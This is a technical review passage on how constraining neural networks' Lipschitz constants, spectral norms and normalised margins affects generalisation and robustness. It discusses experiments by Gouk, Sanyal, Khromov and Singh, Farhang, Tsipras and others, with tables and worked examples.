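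Constraining a quantity can improve generalisation even when the quantity does not predict which networks generalise best. Suppose a researcher trains many networks with the same limit on their spectral norms, and every network reaches that limit. The norms are then all equal and cannot be used to rank the networks, however much the limit improved their generalisation. A quantity can also predict generalisation only because both depend on something else, in which case forcing it to change does not improve generalisation.

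Interventions have their own weakness, because changing L always changes something else about the network. Limiting the weights, for example, can also affect how fast the network trains, the scale of its scores and how closely it fits its data.

### Limiting the norm of each layer

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, hold the norm of every layer at or below a chosen number λ. After each training step, they compute the norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix and replace the matrix with

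W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

Gouk and colleagues scale down any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a limit λ, so that its norm equals λ, and leave the other matrices unchanged. If λ is 4 and a matrix has norm 6, every entry shrinks by a third. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with d layers is then at most λ^d. They apply the rule to the spectral norm and to the matrix norms that correspond to measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates or by the largest absolute change in any one.

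They illustrate the effect with networks trained on the curve sin(x) + cos(19x)/5. The fast wave is a fifth as high as the slow one, but its maximum slope is 3.8 times as large. For some values of λ, the networks fit the slow wave but not the fast one. With λ = 1, the networks failed to fit even the slow wave, although sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Gouk and colleagues suspect the optimisation was at fault, but the loose product bound probably contributed. For example, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes it has a product bound of at least 2. Limiting the product bound to 1 therefore rules out some functions whose true constant is 1.

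The final version of *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* compares the limits with other regularisers on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent over five random seeds, with λ and the other settings tuned on held-out images. All standard deviations were below 0.3 percentage points.

| Method | VGG19 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| No added regulariser | 90.43 | 95.13 |
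| Dropout | 90.46 | 95.46 |
| Penalty on spectral norms | 90.14 | 95.21 |
| Limit on spectral norms | 92.57 | 95.32 |
| Limit on the norm for the largest change | 91.64 | 95.82 |
| Dropout and limit on spectral norms | 91.23 | 95.57 |

Limiting the spectral norms improved VGG19 by about two percentage points and the WideResNet by very little. Khromov and Singh suggest that explicitly controlling L has had limited practical effect because large networks become smooth without it, which would fit the WideResNet result.

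The gain for VGG19 is real but hard to attribute to a small L. In the 2018 experiments, Gouk and colleagues used λ = 4 for one of their VGG19 networks. With 19 weight layers, this allows a product bound of 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion. Some layers exceeded the limit because a single step of power iteration underestimates the spectral norm. With a tighter limit of λ = 2, the network underfitted and validation accuracy was lower.

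The benefit was also larger with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard size across a batch of examples. In the 2018 experiments, limiting the spectral norms of a VGG19 without batch normalisation raised its accuracy from 88.39% to 88.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.14% to 57.51% on CIFAR-100. With batch normalisation, accuracy rose from 90.45% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.17% to 70.19% on CIFAR-100.

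One possible reason is that shrinking the weights just before a normalisation step leaves that step's output unchanged but makes the next update larger relative to the weights. The limit would then act partly as a higher learning rate, which Li and colleagues found can itself reduce the generalisation gap. Consistent with this, WideResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with the limit had much lower test accuracy than the others for the first 120 epochs and caught up only after the learning rate dropped. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gouk and colleagues also limit how far the normalisation step can enlarge a value, which does restrict the function.

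Gouk and colleagues (2020) found similar benefits outside image recognition. On ten data sets of numerical features, batch normalisation with a limit on the norm for the largest change had the highest average accuracy on seven. Its average rank among the 15 methods was 2.6, against 5.9 for batch normalisation alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the published abstract, the gains are most noticeable when training data are scarce.

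### Controlling more than the largest stretch

The spectral norm measures only how much a matrix stretches the direction it stretches most, but the bound of Bartlett and colleagues also has a correction factor that depends on the rest of the matrix. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, therefore also control the stable rank. This is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (its stretch factors) divided by the square of the largest. A matrix that stretches three directions equally has stable rank 3, and one with stretch factors 1, 0.71 and 0.71 has stable rank of about 2.

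Stable rank normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, then shrinks all the singular values except the largest until the stable rank is at most a chosen fraction of its maximum. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, average test accuracy over five runs was 72.4% with ordinary training, 71.5% with the spectral norms set to 1, and 73.2% with the stable rank limited as well.

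The two constrained networks had the same spectral norms, so the product of those norms cannot explain the 1.7-point difference between them. Sanyal and colleagues found that limiting the stable rank made the network less sensitive to random noise in its input. They also evaluated three complexity measures from generalisation theory, and limiting the stable rank most changed the one based on Jacobians at the data. This suggests that the extra constraint smoothed the function where the data lie.

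Networks with a limited stable rank also fitted fewer random labels. Sanyal and colleagues interpret this as a lower capacity to memorise, but they trained all networks of the same architecture for the same number of epochs. Their results therefore show that the constrained networks memorised more slowly, and some might have fitted every label with more training.

### Reducing the double descent peak

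If steepness causes the peak in test loss near the interpolation threshold, limiting it should lower the peak. Khromov and Singh tested this by repeating their width experiment on MNIST1D with limits of 1 and 10 on the product of spectral norms. The limits reduced the peak in both the Lipschitz estimates and the test loss.

This supports a causal role for steepness more directly than the original width experiment does, but Khromov and Singh changed the scaling of the scores along with the limit. A network with small norms has small scores, so they multiplied the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the loss. The temperature was 40 for the limit of 1, 10 for the limit of 10, and 1 for the unlimited networks. Multiplying the scores by 40 also multiplies the gradients for the same prediction errors by 40, which changes training.

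The temperature also means the scores entering the loss could be up to 40 times as steep as the limit of 1 suggests. The figure for the other limit is less certain, because Khromov and Singh describe rescaling each matrix to a norm of at most 10, and in a network with two weight matrices the product of the norms could then be 100.

The outcome measure was cross-entropy loss, which depends partly on the scale of the scores, so a limit that makes the scores smaller can reduce the test loss without correcting any predictions. The experiment would be more informative if it also showed a smaller peak in classification error.

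In another experiment, Khromov and Singh added a multiple of the sampled maximum to the training loss of a network with 256 hidden units, recalculating the maximum over the whole training set every epoch. The test loss improved while the product bound barely changed, so the bound does not have to fall for a network to predict better. A network can become less steep at its training points without smaller weights, for example if the contributions of different units cancel.

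*MaxGain* (2018) has a similar aim but uses a method that needs less computation. It limits how much each layer stretches the values it receives from real data, rather than how much the layer could stretch any vector. The paper also reports better generalisation.

### What dropout and weight decay do to steepness

Khromov and Singh also trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, raising the dropout probability from 0 to 0.4 and, in separate runs, the weight decay from 0 to 0.0025. The sampled maximum steepness fell in both cases, with a little noise for weight decay. These experiments did not measure test error, so they show that the two regularisers make a network smoother but not whether this improves generalisation.

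Dropout increased the product of spectral norms in the networks that Jiang and colleagues compared, so dropout can move the product bound and the sampled maximum in opposite directions, at least in different architectures.

Weight decay may have made the networks smoother by changing the training dynamics rather than by shrinking the weights. Gouk and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in networks with batch normalisation, such as this ResNet20, weight decay changes the effective learning rate and does not regularise the function itself.

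### Setting the normalised margin directly

In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) intervene directly on the ratio. They divide the output margin by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries), with adjustments for layer width and input length. A matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm, so this product is also an upper bound on L, though usually a looser one than the product of spectral norms.

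Their procedure fixes every part of the ratio. They rescale each input to a standard length, which is 28 for an MNIST image. They train with squared error on targets scaled by α, so a perfect fit gives every training point an output margin of α. After each training step, they rescale every layer to a fixed Frobenius norm.

They used this procedure to reverse the result of Bartlett and colleagues, who found larger normalised margins in networks trained on true labels than in networks trained on random labels. They trained two pairs of fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with one network in each pair trained on true labels and the other on random labels. In the pair without weight constraints, the network trained on true labels had the larger spectrally normalised margins, as before. In the other pair, they constrained the weights and set α to 1 for the true labels and 100 for the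 random labels. The network trained on random labels then had the larger margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the network trained on true labels.

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is still correct, but its bounds are almost uninformative for these networks. The network trained on random labels has an error rate of about 90%, so any valid bound on its error must be at least that high. The network trained on true labels has smaller normalised margins, so its bound is even larger, although its error is only 19%.

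This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the margin as a predictor, because Farhang and colleagues set a target margin 100 times as large for the random labels as for the true labels. The network trained on true labels might have reached an even larger margin if they had set a higher target. Glasgow and colleagues' theory concerns how close the margin is to the largest achievable on the same data, which this experiment does not measure.

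Farhang and colleagues avoided the problem by matching the margins of two networks. They trained both with the same architecture and target margin on the same 500 MNIST images, and one also had to fit 1,000 further images with random labels. The two networks had similar margin distributions on the 500 correctly labelled images, but their test accuracies were 81% and 35%. No formula based only on the weight norms and the margins on those 500 images could distinguish them.

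They also matched margins between networks obtained in different ways. They drew random weights until a network classified five MNIST images correctly, then trained a second network by gradient descent to produce the same outputs on those images. They repeated this 1,000 times at each width. At some widths, the average test accuracies of the two groups differed significantly, so the method of finding the weights can affect test accuracy even when the normalised margin is the same.

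### When a larger margin does help

In more ordinary training, the normalised margin did control test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and changed the normalised margin in three ways: varying the scale of the initial weights, varying the target margin without constraining the weights, and fixing both the norms and the target margin. Accuracy rose with the normalised margin each time. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the norms, the three curves nearly coincided. This is good evidence of a causal effect, because a side effect of one method would probably not appear in the same form in the other two.

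They explain the effect with a model of very wide networks. Among random networks that fit the training data with margin γ, the average score at a new input is proportional to γ, and the spread around that average is proportional to the product of the layers' weight scales. The ratio of average to spread is therefore proportional to the normalised margin.

For example, suppose the average score at some input has the correct sign and is half as large as the spread. About 69% of the networks then classify the input correctly. Quadrupling the target margin makes the average twice as large as the spread, so 98% of the networks are correct. Averaging the scores of 16 networks has the same effect, because it reduces the spread by a factor of 4.

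Farhang and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks to tell even digits from odd ones. A single network with a large normalised margin was as accurate as the average of many networks with small margins. Accuracy also grew very similarly in the model and in the trained networks.

In this model, a large margin helps because the part of the function learned from the data outweighs the random part. It cannot help if the learned part is wrong. With random labels, the average score is unrelated to the true class, so a larger margin only makes useless predictions more consistent. This explains both the counterexamples and the ordinary cases, and is consistent with Cheng and Spiegel's experiments, in which averaging networks reduced the double descent peak.

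### Training for a guaranteed distance

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) use the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant as a training target in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They add √2·L·c to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and c is the minimum distance from the decision boundary they want to guarantee. The correct class must then lead by more than √2·L·c, which is about 7.1 when c = 0.5 and L = 10.

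The network has to increase the margin relative to the bound. Scaling up the scores does not help, because the required lead grows with them.

If the bound on L is 100 times the true value, the network has to keep its training points 100 times as far from the boundary as intended. Where points of different classes are too close together for that, the network cannot meet the requirement for all of them and may lose correct predictions that a tighter bound would have allowed.

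### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself rule out any accurate classifier. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Pay attention to your loss*. If two classes are at least a distance 2m apart, the score

½ × (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class)

has the correct sign on both classes and never changes faster than the input, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its output margin is at least m at every point of either class, which guarantees an input margin of m. The classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust.

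Whether training finds such a classifier depends on the loss and its temperature. Suppose a dataset has 99 negative examples at x = 0 and one positive example at x = 1, and the classifier's score is x − b, which has slope 1 and a decision boundary at x = b. Cross-entropy with temperature 1 is lowest at b = 4.6. This boundary is far from all the data, but the positive example is classified as negative, so accuracy is 99%. No other score function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a lower loss.

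| Temperature | Best boundary b | Accuracy | Distance from the negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 100% | 0.56 |

At temperature 1, correctly classified examples still have a substantial loss, and the combined loss of 99 of them is greater than the loss from a single error. At temperature 40, an example just 0.5 from the boundary has almost no loss if it is on the correct side, so errors account for most of the total. L is 1 in both rows, so the temperature alone sets the balance between accuracy and distance. The temperatures in Khromov and Singh's experiment therefore matter as much as the limits.

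When the classes overlap, the conflict may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other features is only weakly correlated with the label. If there are 900 of them, each Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label, the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier can be very accurate by relying on them.

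An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, which makes them look exactly like those of the opposite class. The classifier based on their sum is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a change of 0.2 cannot reverse that feature's sign.

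Every classifier faces this conflict in the example. After the attack, an input whose strong feature matches its label looks just like an unattacked input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. The strong feature matches the label in 95% of inputs and is wrong in 5%, so accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

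However, the conflict depends on how one measures distance. Changing 900 features by 0.2 each moves the input a straight-line distance of 6, while reversing the strong feature moves it just over 1. A typical input is a straight-line distance of about 3 from the boundary of the classifier based on the weak features, but only 1 from the boundary of the classifier based on the strong feature. By this measure, the more accurate classifier has the larger input margin, so this example does not show that class stability and accuracy conflict.

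In practice, robust training often lowers accuracy, as it did for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured. But adversarial training also changes the loss and the training data, so their comparison does not show that the larger distances caused the lower accuracy.

### Making the product bound tighter through training

Much of the difficulty in these experiments comes from limiting the Lipschitz constant L through a loose upper bound. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the product bound works well if the architecture and training help keep it tight.

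The product bound is loose partly because different weights can represent the same function. For example, relu(x) + relu(y), with all its weights equal to 1, has a Lipschitz constant and a product bound of √2. Multiplying x by 100 before its ReLU and by 0.01 afterwards leaves the function the same but raises the product bound to about 100. Kuang and colleagues took a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST and searched for the rescaling with the smallest product bound.

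| Method | Upper bound on L | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

The product bound is also loose because it ignores biases. The function relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has L = 1, but without the bias of −1 it is zero everywhere. Both versions have the same weights, so the product bound is 2 for both. Semidefinite methods such as LipSDP also ignore biases, so their bounds must hold for the worst-case biases.

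Kuang and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos(x) and sin(x). A sine wave with any shift is a weighted sum of these two, so the network can represent the shift in its weights and does not need biases. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but its product bound is 2 when it is written as a network with biases. When it is written in terms of cos(x) and sin(x), both weights are zero, and so is the bound. The pair also always changes exactly as fast as x, so no unit can become inactive and loosen the bound.

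At most of the limits on L tested, networks of this type reached a lower cross-entropy than four established designs for Lipschitz-limited networks. Used as autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it, they had a reconstruction error 12–24% lower than that of principal component analysis. These results show that a strict limit need not prevent a good fit. However, they compare methods at the same limit, so they do not show whether networks with a smaller L predict better.

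Standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, whatever the size of its weights, so limiting a transformer's weight matrices is not enough to bound its Lipschitz constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) addresses this problem.
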